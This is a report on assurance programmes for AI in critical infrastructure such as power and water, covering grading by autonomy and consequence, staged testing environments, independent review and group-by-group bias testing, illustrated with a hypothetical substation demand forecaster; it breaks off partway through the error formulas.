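# Assurance programmes for AI in critical infrastructure: testing for bias, robustness and resilience

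## What does AI do in critical infrastructure, and what does it mean to assure it?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and telecoms. In this report, "operator" means the organisation that runs such a system, not its control-room staff. Operators already use AI for a good deal of routine work. Electricity companies use it to forecast demand, water companies to look for leaks, and railways to sort photographs of track for cracks. A nuclear site can use it to search decades of maintenance records. An assurance programme is the ongoing set of roles, tests, records and decisions an operator uses to find out whether it can rely on its AI systems, and for what.

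AI failures in critical infrastructure can have physical consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares utilities with banks. A model that fails at a bank may send someone a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility can cut off power or water. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and the paper argues that AI is now repeating this pattern with more at stake.

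### Where the AI sits

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. It includes the sensor on a transformer, the controller that opens a valve, the screen on which control-room staff watch both and, under the definition of the US standards institute NIST, a building's fire-control system. A fault in OT can make equipment move, overheat or stop.

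Engineers commonly describe an operator's equipment with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and networks in levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process (level 0) to the corporate network (level 5). In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries including the US, published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The table assigns AI uses to levels as that guidance does.

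| Level | What is there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves | Mainly a source of data for training models and spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Lightweight, ready-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems (SCADA) and control-room screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
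| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, and "historians", the databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the operator has exported from the OT network.

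The risks a tester has to consider depend on the level at which the AI runs. An error at level 1 can act on equipment before anyone sees it. At level 3 a planner reads a recommendation and may reject it, and at level 4 a bad summary mostly wastes time, unless someone passes it down to a lower level as fact. The level of the computer is therefore only a first guide to risk, since a forecast from an office server can still determine what the control room does the next morning. Operators also do not always choose the level, because, as CISA notes, some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

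### The kinds of AI and how common they are

Predictive machine learning finds patterns in past data and returns a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a pump will fail this month. It is comparatively easy to test because its predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. It usually does this in a simulator, since no operator would let it experiment on a working pumping station. Its output is an action, such as charging a battery now or waiting, which testers have to judge by its consequences.

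A large language model takes in and produces text. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and the model can produce statements that are plausible but false. An agent is software that acts independently towards a goal, often with a language model at its core. It might read an alarm log, look up a manual and then open a repair order. A tester has to examine this whole chain of steps and what the agent has permission to access or change. These systems supplement the conventional statistics and hand-written control logic that engineers have used for many years.

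Estimates of how widely operators use each kind of AI vary considerably with who runs the survey and how. The consultancy Deloitte, which sells services to utilities, surveyed one executive at each of 60 investor-owned US electricity companies in April 2026. All 60 companies were piloting or deploying what Deloitte calls traditional AI, which is mostly predictive machine learning. The share was 68% for generative AI, which includes language models, 42% for "physical AI" such as drones and robots, and 38% for agents. These figures include pilots. In maintenance, where deployment had gone furthest, between 35% and 52% of companies had moved past the pilot stage, depending on the task.

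The research firm S&P Global (2026) asked utilities and oil and gas companies which kinds of AI they had "fully integrated" across the organisation, and the order was almost reversed, with generative AI at 35%, agents at 27%, rules-based AI at 24% and pattern recognition at 23%. The samples differ, but the wording of the question probably explains more of the reversal. A whole company can use a writing assistant, whereas a model that predicts transformer faults serves one department, even if that department relies on it heavily. Neither survey gives a separate figure for reinforcement learning.

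Estimates for individual uses also vary. S&P Global reports that 74% of utilities use AI for demand forecasting and 75% for predictive maintenance, while the survey in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* gives 62% and 53%. Both sources show that a majority use it for forecasting, but their figures differ too much for the exact percentages to be reliable.

Official European figures are lower and cover more sectors. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 34% of electricity and utility companies in the EU used at least one AI technology in 2025, against 20% of all companies. Transport and storage was among the sectors generally below 12%. Information and communication was above 60%, but that group includes software developers as well as telecoms providers. Use among utilities has risen steeply since 2021, when the figure for electricity, gas and water supply was 9%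 according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, though the two groupings may not match exactly. These statistics count a company that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that runs pumps with AI, so they show little about AI in OT.

Security teams also use AI, though the evidence comes from surveys funded by security suppliers. The security company Bridewell commissioned a survey of 600 security staff in UK infrastructure organisations. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* says that 36% of organisations used AI to automate their response to incidents and 35% to help hunt for intruders. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) announced the results of a survey that two suppliers co-sponsored. In that survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning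 AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function.

The most important figure for assurance is how often AI acts on equipment without a person in between, but the data on this are the weakest. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for operational technology. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports growth in forecasting and planning but only limited use in real-time autonomous control of grids. The two accounts are consistent if Lee is describing early adopters and Verdantix most of the sector. Energy companies are aiming for more autonomy than either account describes. By S&P Global's count, about a quarter of the AI projects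 they funded in the past year aimed at full autonomy, although that includes office projects. Companies had terminated 34% of their projects, 9% after deployment. Any checks that 9% had passed did not establish whether the systems were worth keeping.

### A hypothetical forecaster

A hypothetical electricity distributor has 400 substations and uses a machine-learning model each day to forecast the next day's demand at each one, based on past meter readings, the calendar and the weather forecast. The model's average error is 3%, so at a substation that turns out to draw 20 megawatts, the forecast is typically off by about 0.6 megawatts. The distributor's older statistical method has an average error of 5%, or 1 megawatt at the same substation. The distributor keeps that method as its fallback, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when staff cannot rely on the AI.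 Control-room staff use the forecasts to decide which equipment they can switch off for repair and where they may need spare capacity. The model does not control any equipment. This is an ordinary use of AI. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google in a shift towards AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### What assurance adds to testing

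The 3% figure alone is not enough to decide whether the forecaster is good enough. Assurance helps people get from a test result to that decision. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system, and for infrastructure it helps to add "for a stated use". Measuring produces the 3% figure. Evaluating means asking how bad the misses are, when they happen, and whether the old method would have done better on those days. Communicating means giving the answer and its limits to the people who decide. They might accept the forecaster for planning repairs but refuse to let it trigger switching automatically.

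Several neighbouring words name parts of this work, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Verification checks a system against its specification, for example whether the forecaster delivers a figure for all 400 substations before the planning deadline. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, which suits a small piece of control logic much better than a large neural network. Validation checks that the system does the job people need in the setting where they need it. A forecaster can meet its whole specification and still fail validation if the specification required a low average error but control room staff needed warning of the peaks.

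An audit is a review against a rule or policy. A compliance audit of the distributor would check whether staff ran the tests that company policy requires, and a bias audit would look for unfair patterns in the model's inputs and outputs. Certification is a formal statement, usually from an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a named standard. Sellers can easily show it to buyers, but it covers only what the standard covers.

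An assurance programme draws on all of these. It often gathers the results in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". This is awkward for infrastructure operators because, according to CISA, international AI standards mostly fit office IT. The statement is more useful if read as meaning that operators must write down their own thresholds and defend them until better standards arrive. Taken literally, it would reduce much of the current work on AI in OT to advice.

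### Bias, robustness and resilience

Bias is systematic error that falls in one direction, or that affects some places, assets or people more than others. Biased errors accumulate in the same place instead of cancelling out over a year as random errors do. Discrimination against people, which is what the word suggests in everyday use, is one form of bias. A model that always underestimates the wear on one make of pump is also biased.

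Robustness is the ability to keep acceptable performance when inputs or operating conditions change within stated limits. The limits are essential because no model performs acceptably in all conditions. A system's validated range is the set of conditions in which testers have found its performance acceptable. If the distributor has tested its forecaster only on days up to 30°C, the 3% figure is not evidence of how it will perform at 38°C. A system can also leave its validated range gradually, as customers install heat pumps and sensors age. Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs as the plant, its sensors or its surroundings diverge from the conditions in the training data.

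An AI system can be robust and still biased. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster forecasts too low at the rural substations, by about the same margin in frost, heat and storm. Its performance barely changes with conditions, so it is robust, and a robustness test that compares average errors between mild and stormy days would miss the bias.

Adversarial robustness is robustness against someone who deliberately tries to make the system fail. It needs its own tests because an attacker chooses which errors to introduce. The forecaster might stay accurate with fifty dead meters scattered over the network, yet make large errors when an intruder shifts a few well-chosen temperature readings by two degrees. Testers therefore begin by stating what an assumed attacker wants, knows and can change. This statement is called a threat model, and a claim that a model "withstands attack" means very little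 without it.

Resilience is the whole service's ability to limit harm when the AI fails, and to recover. Suppose the forecaster fails whenever its weather feed stops. The model is fragile, but the service can still be resilient if it has a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the AI's inputs or outputs in operation and can override it. The monitor detects the missing feed and switches to the older method. For a day the control room works with 5% error instead of 3%, and no customer loses power. A service with an excellent model can also lack resilience. A distributor may retire the old method and let its staff forget how to plan without the model, a loss of skill that CISA lists among the risks of relying on AI. It then has no fallback when the model first fails seriously.

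### Why these systems are hard to test

Software companies often find faults by releasing a product to a few users first. Infrastructure operators have much less room to do this, because a fault may damage a transformer or cut off someone's water supply.

The failures that matter most are also rare. A one-year trial has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including a once-in-ten-years heatwave, and historical records contain few such days. Operators further reduce the number of failures in the data by stepping in before equipment fails, so the data show the intervention instead. CISA says that safety-related edge cases, which are unusual situations at the limits of safe operation, are difficult to capture in data, and it recommends drawing on the knowledge of plant operators.

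Old equipment makes it harder to build a faithful test copy. Much of it lacks standard data formats and has little spare computing power. Some operators do not know exactly what they own, so a test bench may omit a device and its faults. Martin Riley of Bridewell told Computer Weekly that control engineers can explain precisely how a safety system works but not which network lies behind it or how many devices are connected to it.

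A correct answer can also be useless if it arrives late. Electrical protection may have to act within a fraction of a second, and a model that responds in time on a fast test computer can be too slow on an old controller. A minute's delay hardly matters for a day-ahead forecaster. Timing requirements vary by sector and are strictest where the AI takes part in control.

Operators may learn less than they should from AI failures. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says few utilities could reconstruct what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is a single opinion from the trade press, but Lee makes a similar complaint about OT incidents in general, saying that too many organisations have collected too little data to find the cause. Without those records, testers cannot design tests based on past failures.

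The usual answer is to approach the live system in stages. CISA advises operators to start on equipment built for testing, then to use more realistic systems outside production, including "hardware in the loop", where a real controller runs against a simulated plant, and only then to enter production. A cautious first step in production is shadow running, in which the AI works on live data but its outputs have no effect. The hypothetical distributor could run its forecaster beside the old method through a winter and compare the two every morning at no risk to customers. However, because nobody acts on the outputs, shadow running cannot show whether staff will come to trust the model too much or ignore it when it is right.

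## How does an assurance programme run from start to finish?

Shadow running, like any other test, is useful only once an operator has decided what the AI is for and how much error to accept. An assurance programme therefore starts well before testing and continues for as long as the system is in service. The table sets out a typical sequence. How it divides the work draws on the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, and on *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public services.

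| Stage | What it produces | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of AI components and of everything that relies on them | Plant engineers and security staff |
| Grading | A rating for autonomy and for the consequences of failure | Plant engineers |
| Intended use and limits | A written statement of use, conditions and acceptable error | Plant engineers and control-room staff |
| Data checks | A record of where the data came from and what they lack | Data scientists, with plant engineers |
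| Test plan | A list of tests, environments and pass marks | Data scientists and security staff; an independent reviewer approves it |
| Testing | Results for one fixed version of the system | Test engineers; the reviewer repeats the most important tests |
| Decision | Permission, permission with conditions, or refusal | The senior manager who answers for the service |
| Monitoring in service | Records, alarms and repeat tests | Control-room staff and data scientists |

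The order matters because people who write acceptance limits after seeing the results tend to set them where the system passes. Operators sometimes have to go back a stage. For example, if the data checks reveal no records from hot days, the operator must find more data or narrow the intended use.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the other agencies built their guidance around four principles. They wrote it mainly for machine learning, language models and agents, though operators can also apply it to older statistical methods.

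"Understand AI" covers the risks, secure development of the system and staff training. The agencies want staff to be able to check AI outputs against an independent source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

The principle "Consider AI use in the OT domain" begins with whether the operator needs AI at all, since an established technology may do the job with less complexity. It also covers protecting OT data, dealing with vendors and the difficulty of fitting AI to old equipment. The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

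"Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks" is the principle closest to an assurance programme. It calls for commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the head of information security, and involvement from OT, IT, AI and security specialists. Operators should give data owners, model developers and users clear responsibilities, audit the arrangements regularly and keep checking performance. Early tests can use crude set-ups so that staff can repeat them quickly. Software copies of controllers save time when a test does not depend on physical effects. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

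"Embed oversight and failsafe practices" covers AI in service. Operators should log inputs and outputs, define safe operating bounds, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell which of them acted.

The agencies also want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, which can change their assessment of a system. Suppose the hypothetical distributor adds an overload warning to its forecaster, and 4 of its 400 substations will be overloaded tomorrow. If the warning catches all 4 but also goes off for 5% of the other 396, staff receive about 24 warnings, of which about 20 are false. Staff may soon stop reading the warnings if five in six are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

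The guidance is voluntary, and it works better as a list of duties than as a test standard, as its worked example shows. A fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and measures success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. Failure detection only has to be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". An operator that copied this example could meet all three targets with a model that misses the most dangerous kind of failure, so it would also need to set limits on missed failures and false alarms.

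### Finding the AI

The inventory should include both the AI and the components that rely on it. For the hypothetical distributor, that means the forecaster and the planning spreadsheet that takes in its figures each afternoon. If the distributor lists only the forecaster, nobody will think to check the spreadsheet when the model changes.

AI inside purchased equipment is harder to find. CISA recommends that operators use their contracts to make vendors disclose AI features and supply a software bill of materials (a list of the product's software components). The minimum contents of this list are the same for AI as for any other software, so an operator that wants to know about training data will probably have to ask separately. Operators should also find out where the vendor hosts the model, whether the vendor trains on their data, and whether the product works without a constant internet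 connection. The vendor should have to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and the operator should control whether AI features are on. An inventory also goes out of date, because a vendor can add an AI feature in a routine update.

### Grading by autonomy and consequence

Operators cannot test every system on the list equally hard, so they use grading to decide where to spend the effort. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) related an AI system's autonomy to the significance of its failure, in a paper they said was neither a requirement nor guidance. The safety consultancy Adelard extended this approach in two reports for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), both dated March 2026. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) proposes four levels of autonomy, and *Route Map for regulating and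 deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives each a relative risk.

| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information that staff may use in a decision | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions, which staff must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator; staff can veto them | Medium |
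| Full autonomy | Plans and takes complex sequences of actions across several systems, probably with little oversight | High |

The levels differ in how well people can foresee what the system might do. Staff can usually verify information by other means. Advice is harder to check because the reasons behind it matter too. When the system has limited control, engineers can at least list the main ways a single output can go wrong, such as being too high or too low. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous system might take, so a monitor could only react once the plant had entered an unsafe state.

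A separate table rates the consequences of failure. Its columns show how much a failure would affect the functions that keep the plant safe, and its rows show whether anyone would notice it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if a conventional monitor would catch it or it would be obvious to a person. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong outputs, which can go unnoticed until they start to harm other parts of the plant. An operator that puts a system in the "no impact" column has to show that the system cannot interfere with safety. Even a system with no safety role can interfere if its constant false alarms distract control room staff.

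Adelard leaves out the likelihood of failure because it is very hard to estimate for some AI failures, such as those on unfamiliar inputs. This omission is important because engineers normally judge risk by likelihood and severity together. The ratings are also relative. An advisory system rated low for autonomy can still pose a high risk if it could mislead staff during a critical operation. Adelard does not merge the two tables into a single grade, so an operator needs its own rule for combining them. Taking the higher of the two ratings is simple and cautious.

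The route map uses these ideas to suggest an order of deployment:

- Systems with minimal safety risk come first, such as maintenance predictions, alarm sorting and chat assistants for staff.
- Next come systems with a safety-related role that conventional equipment can keep within bounds. An example is an AI that can trip a plant, with a conventional system as backup.
- A harder group consists of systems that conventional equipment cannot fully monitor but whose failure is tolerable, perhaps because the plant has a safe state to fall back to. A simpler, more explainable model might have a veto over the main one.
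- Safety-critical uses come last, with tight constraints and an argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Adelard advises developing assurance techniques for everything up to limited control before tackling full autonomy. It judges that the UK nuclear industry is still early in the first phase, which is mostly research.

### Grading the forecaster and setting its limits

The hypothetical forecaster supplies demand figures and suggests no actions, so it belongs at the information level, with a low rating. If the distributor later adds software that proposes which circuits to switch off, the system will move up to the advice level.

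To rate the consequences, the distributor first has to replace the nuclear idea of a safety function with its own equivalent, which is keeping the supply on and the equipment within its limits. A bad forecast could lead staff to take a transformer out of service on a day when they need it. The network's protection equipment does not use the forecast and would still act, so the distributor rates the impact as minor. Staff would notice a forecast of zero at once, but a forecast 8% too low for a cold evening would look reasonable, and nobody would discover the error until demand rose. The failure is therefore undetectable in Adelard's sense, which makes the consequence rating medium. The distributor takes the higher rating and grades the forecaster as medium.

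The distributor then writes down what it will accept. All the figures below are hypothetical.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Planning repairs and spare capacity for the next day; no automatic switching |
| Range to validate | Daily maximum temperatures from −5°C to 30°C; at least 95% of meters reporting; a weather forecast no more than six hours old |
| Average error | At most 3.5% across all substations, and lower than the old method's on the same days |
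| Individual substations | An average error of at most 8% at any one of them |
| Peak days | On each substation's ten days of highest demand in the year, at most one forecast that is more than 5% too low |
| Delivery | All 400 forecasts by 4 p.m. |
| Return to the old method | Conditions outside the validated range, or an average error above 5% over seven days |

Peak days have their own limit because a yearly average can hide large errors on them. A model with an average error of 2.8% on 355 days and 10% on the ten peak days still averages 3.0% over the year. At a substation drawing 20 megawatts, the peak-day error would be 2 megawatts, when the network has the least spare capacity. The trigger for returning to the old method is 5%, the error at which the model is, on average, no more accurate than that method.

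The range is only a proposal until testing, and the distributor may have to shrink it after seeing the results. Adelard adds that the range should describe how often conditions occur as well as their limits, because a learned model usually performs best on the conditions most common in its training data. A winter with 60 very cold days instead of 20 could stay within the forecaster's temperature limits and still raise its average error.

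### Checking the data

Adelard groups the checks on training and test data under three headings. Relevance means the data suit the intended application. Integrity means the records are trustworthy, with correct labels, no important gaps and protection from tampering. The third heading, sufficiency and completeness, means there are enough data and they cover the conditions in which people will use the system, including faults such as failed sensors.

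Training data that match normal operation contain few emergencies, so a model trained on them may do badly in emergencies. Developers can add extra rare cases, for example by training a leak detector on a larger share of leaks than it would meet in service. If a tester then measures performance on the same mixture, the false-alarm figure will not apply to normal operation. Developers should therefore note in the data record what they added or removed and why.

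### The test plan and the ladder of environments

A test plan must first specify exactly what is being tested. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) calls this the target of evaluation and includes the data pipelines, interfaces, operating environment and protective controls along with the model. The paper's framework is conceptual and not yet validated in practice, but this part of it is sound. If the distributor tests only the model, it will miss a fault that makes other software pass temperatures to the model in the wrong units. The plan should also name the version being tested, because the results apply only to that version.

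The grade determines how much testing to do, but some tests should be mandatory. In *Statement 28*, the Australian government says its agencies "must" test AI under load, with injected faults and in extreme conditions, but only "should" carry out adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system. This distinction may suit an ordinary government office, but it is hard to defend for AI that influences OT, where operators already expect hostile intruders.

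Testers then work through a series of increasingly realistic environments, each of which leaves something out.

| Environment | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data | Typical error, weak spots by place or season, comparison with the old method | Conditions missing from the records; what would have happened had the AI acted |
| Simulation or digital twin | Behaviour in rare or dangerous conditions; the effects of the AI's actions | Anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
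| Hardware in the loop | Delays, incompatible data formats, faults in real controllers | Physical effects missing from the simulated plant |
| Shadow running | Behaviour on live data, with real gaps and delays | How staff respond; how the AI's own actions change the plant |
| Limited live use | Real effects on staff decisions and, where the AI has control, on equipment | Rare events that do not occur during the trial; problems elsewhere on the network |

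Historical data are cheap to obtain and the obvious place to start. Developers usually split one set of records, train the model on one part and test it on the other. According to Adelard, this shows that the model fits the data but not that it will behave as intended in service, because the test won't reveal a fault common to both parts. If a substation's meters have read low for years, the forecaster will learn the low figures, and the test data will contain the same error. Testers can also make the test too easy by accident. The distributor's archive contains the temperatures that actually occurred, but the forecaster in service will have only a weather forecast, so a test that uses the recorded temperatures will underestimate the error.

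A simulation can produce a 38°C day whenever the tester wants one. A digital twin is a simulation kept up to date with data from a particular plant. Operators can test an AI's plan on the twin before carrying it out, which is valuable where a plan is much easier to check than to find. But even detailed simulations simplify, and developers have a poor understanding of how small differences in data affect a trained model. Adelard therefore suggests using simulated data to supplement other sources, and doubts that it can support much confidence alone. The same caution applies to test results.

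Hardware-in-the-loop testing matters most for AI that sends commands to equipment. The forecaster sends none, so the distributor can skip this step and run the model on the actual office server and data links instead.

Shadow running also suits some systems better than others. A demand forecast hardly changes demand, so the distributor can fairly compare it with actual demand. With an AI designed to charge and discharge a battery, comparisons become less and less informative after its first disagreement with the existing controller, because the real battery then holds a different amount of energy from the amount the AI would have left in it.

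For limited live use, the distributor might let staff rely on the forecaster at 20 of the 400 substations while the old method runs alongside. If all 20 were urban, they would provide almost no evidence about rural substations, where the meters and customers differ.

Regulators sometimes use "sandbox" to mean a joint exercise with industry rather than a test environment. ONR (2026) published the findings of a seven-month sandbox in which the regulator and the nuclear industry explored how to assure computer vision and data classification systems. This kind of sandbox can settle what evidence a regulator would want before an operator spends money producing it.

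### The decision and life in service

The senior manager compares the results with the limits and decides whether to allow, restrict or reject the system. If the system enters service, staff monitor it, and changes can mean repeating earlier stages of the programme.

With conventional software, engineers can often show that a correction affects only one part of the program and retest only that part. Adelard finds this largely impossible with machine learning, because even reordering the training data can significantly change the model. Any change to the data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation. A new sensor or a change to the plant can also make the old test data unsuitable. An operator should therefore work out the cost of repeated testing before buying the system. If the distributor wants to retrain its forecaster every month, it needs tests it can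 afford to run that often. Repeated testing of a language model costs more if a person has to judge each answer.

### An industrial method: DNV's recommended practice

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, energy equipment and other industrial systems, published *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671) in 2023. This 73-page recommended practice applies to any AI-enabled system and offers a way to build the argument that a system is trustworthy, whereas CISA's guidance is mostly a list of things to do. An operator could use CISA's guidance to decide what to cover and DNV's to connect the evidence into that argument.

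DNV (2023) said a new method was needed because its certificates normally last three to five years, but each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI system. This is true at most of systems that keep learning in service. A forecaster that changes only when staff retrain it is much more stable, although the conditions around it still drift. DNV recommends that operators repeat the assurance continuously, or at least as often as the system changes, and this applies to both kinds of system.

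Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* summarises the six principles behind the practice. Assurers should identify stakeholders, argue from evidence, examine the whole system, concentrate on risk, divide the work into modules and cover the full life cycle. Examining the whole system matters because an AI component's accuracy or bias affects people only through how they use it. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation by DNV researcher Hafver (2025), distinguishes testing the AI from testing a system that contains it.

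*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes an assurance case with one module for each guarantee made about a part of the system. Each organisation assures its own component, and "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent with one another. For example, the hypothetical distributor's weather supplier might guarantee that its temperature forecasts are accurate to within two degrees on 95% of days. The supplier's module would contain the evidence for this guarantee, and the distributor's module would rely on the guarantee. If the supplier changed its methods and could no longer keep the guarantee, the distributor would know which part of its own argument to review.

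Such a scheme depends on contracts that cover every important interaction between the parts. DNV (2026) warns that examining the AI alone cannot detect unintended interactions, and a contract cannot cover an interaction that nobody has thought of, so operators still need tests of the assembled system. DNV also sells assurance services and benefits when companies adopt its method.

DNV and Adelard emphasise different effects of autonomy on risk. Adelard rates the relative risk as low while the AI only informs or advises, and higher once it can act. DNV uses a broader term, "agency", which increases with the AI's authority and autonomy and decreases with human oversight. It holds that more agency can sometimes reduce overall risk, because an AI may do a task better or faster than a person. Adelard similarly allows an operator to justify an AI's risks by the greater risks it prevents. The two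 views are compatible if operators use the risk grade to set how much evidence they need, and compare the AI with the alternative to decide whether to use it. For example, a fast automatic controller may be safer than a tired person, but the operator needs strong evidence of that before relying on it.

### Who does the work, and why the reviewer should be separate

Plant engineers know what a wrong output would do to the equipment and which combinations of readings are physically impossible. They should write the limits with the control-room staff who will use the system. Data scientists understand the model and can explain why it fails on certain days. Security staff write the threat model and trace the routes by which an intruder could reach the data. None of these groups can do the job alone. For example, a data scientist may discard a strange reading as an error when an engineer would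 recognise it as the first sign of a fault.

An independent reviewer checks the work of all three. CISA lists leaders, technical experts and security teams as key participants but no separate reviewer, though it does call for regular audits. The UK public-service framework includes external assessors "where applicable". Nuclear practice is stricter. Adelard cites two established UK regulatory requirements, "production excellence" (evidence that the builders worked well) and "independent confidence building measures" (independent checks on the result).

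Builders want their system to pass, but even honest builders can overstate how well it performs. Suppose the distributor's data scientists try 20 versions of a model, all with a true average error of 3.3%. Chance makes each measured error vary, typically by about 0.2 percentage points. If the measurements vary independently, the best of the 20 will show an error of about 2.9%. The team will choose that version and report an error that is too low. A reviewer who tests it on data the team has never seen will measure an error close to 3.3%.

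Builders also carry their assumptions into their tests. A team that did not think of a failed weather feed when designing the model is unlikely to think of it when writing the test plan. The reviewer should therefore be able to add tests and report directly to the manager who makes the decision. A small operator may have to borrow a reviewer from another department. That person will probably know the model less well than its builders, but can still withhold a set of test data from them and refuse any change to the limits after the results arrive.

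## How are models tested for bias?

Even an independent reviewer with fresh test data can miss a serious fault by looking only at the average. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster has an error of 9% at 40 of the distributor's 400 substations, all of them rural, and 2.33% at the other 360. Its average error is still 3% ((40 × 9 + 360 × 2.33) ÷ 400), which meets the distributor's 3.5% limit. But at the rural substations it is much worse than the old method, assuming that method's usual 5% error holds there. The forecaster would fail the separate limit of 8% at any one substation, but it would pass if its error at the 40 rural substations were 7.9%. Testers therefore also need to compare errors between groups of substations.

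People use the word "bias" for two concerns. The technical concern is whether a model makes larger or more one-sided errors for some assets, seasons or sites. The other is whether using the model burdens some people unfairly. ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) has separate terms for them, defining bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups, and using "fairness" for outcomes and their effect on society.

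A model can be less accurate in some places without causing unfair outcomes. For example, large errors at a disused reservoir harm nobody. Outcomes can also be unfair when a model is equally accurate everywhere, for example if the operator always restores service to the areas with the highest demand first and leaves villages until last.

### Where bias comes from

An ISO/IEC report sorts the sources of unwanted bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. In *Operationalising AI bias standards*, Smith (2023) counts 23 types of bias defined in the report. For infrastructure operators, many bias problems begin in the data.

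Sensor coverage is rarely even. According to *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026), water-scarce regions tend to have frequent, detailed observations, while remote or water-rich areas often have sparse records. Models built on this data then predict better in the well-sampled regions than elsewhere. A permanent gap in coverage is a bias problem because it causes errors in the same places year after year, whereas a sensor that fails at random is mainly a robustness problem.

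Early maintenance prevents failures that would otherwise appear in the data, so it causes bias when some sites receive more of it than others. If a water company has always replaced pumps early at its most important stations, a model trained on its records may predict that those pumps are unusually reliable. If managers use that prediction to justify less maintenance, they cut back the work that was preventing failures.

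Some faults are never recorded in the database. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) describes work with the city government of Tallahassee, Florida, where officials struggled to learn in real time which areas had power after a hurricane. Areas that sent in 10 or fewer repair requests had outages 34.19% longer than areas that sent in more. The lack of requests may not have caused the delay, since those areas may have been harder to reach. But a model that treats requests as a measure of damage could wrongly classify areas with few or no requests as having power.

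Labels, the recorded answers from which a model learns, can also be wrong. *Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets* (2016), a paper on electricity theft and similar losses, warns that some inspection results are incorrect because fraudsters may have bribed or threatened the technicians. Ordinary testing will not reveal these errors, or those from meters that have always read low, because the test data contain the same mistakes. The operator needs some independent answers, for instance from a second inspector who visits a random sample of sites, including sites the model has not flagged.

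Engineering decisions can add bias even when the data are good. If developers train the forecaster to minimise total error in megawatts, a small percentage improvement at a large urban substation will reduce that error more than a large percentage improvement at a small rural one.

### Measuring error group by group

Testers should choose the groups before they see any results, so that they cannot pick the comparisons that look best. For the forecaster, useful groups include urban and rural substations, seasons, and substations with many or few working meters. Testers should also check some combinations of these, because the forecaster may fail only at rural substations in frost. They cannot check every combination, because each further split leaves less data in each group.

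For each group, testers then calculate the measures that suit the model's output. For a numerical forecast, let f be the forecast, a the actual value and n the number of forecasts in the group:

- Mean signed error (%) = (100 ÷ n) × Σ (f − a) ÷ a
- Mean absolute error (%) = (100 ÷ n) × Σ |f − a| ÷ a

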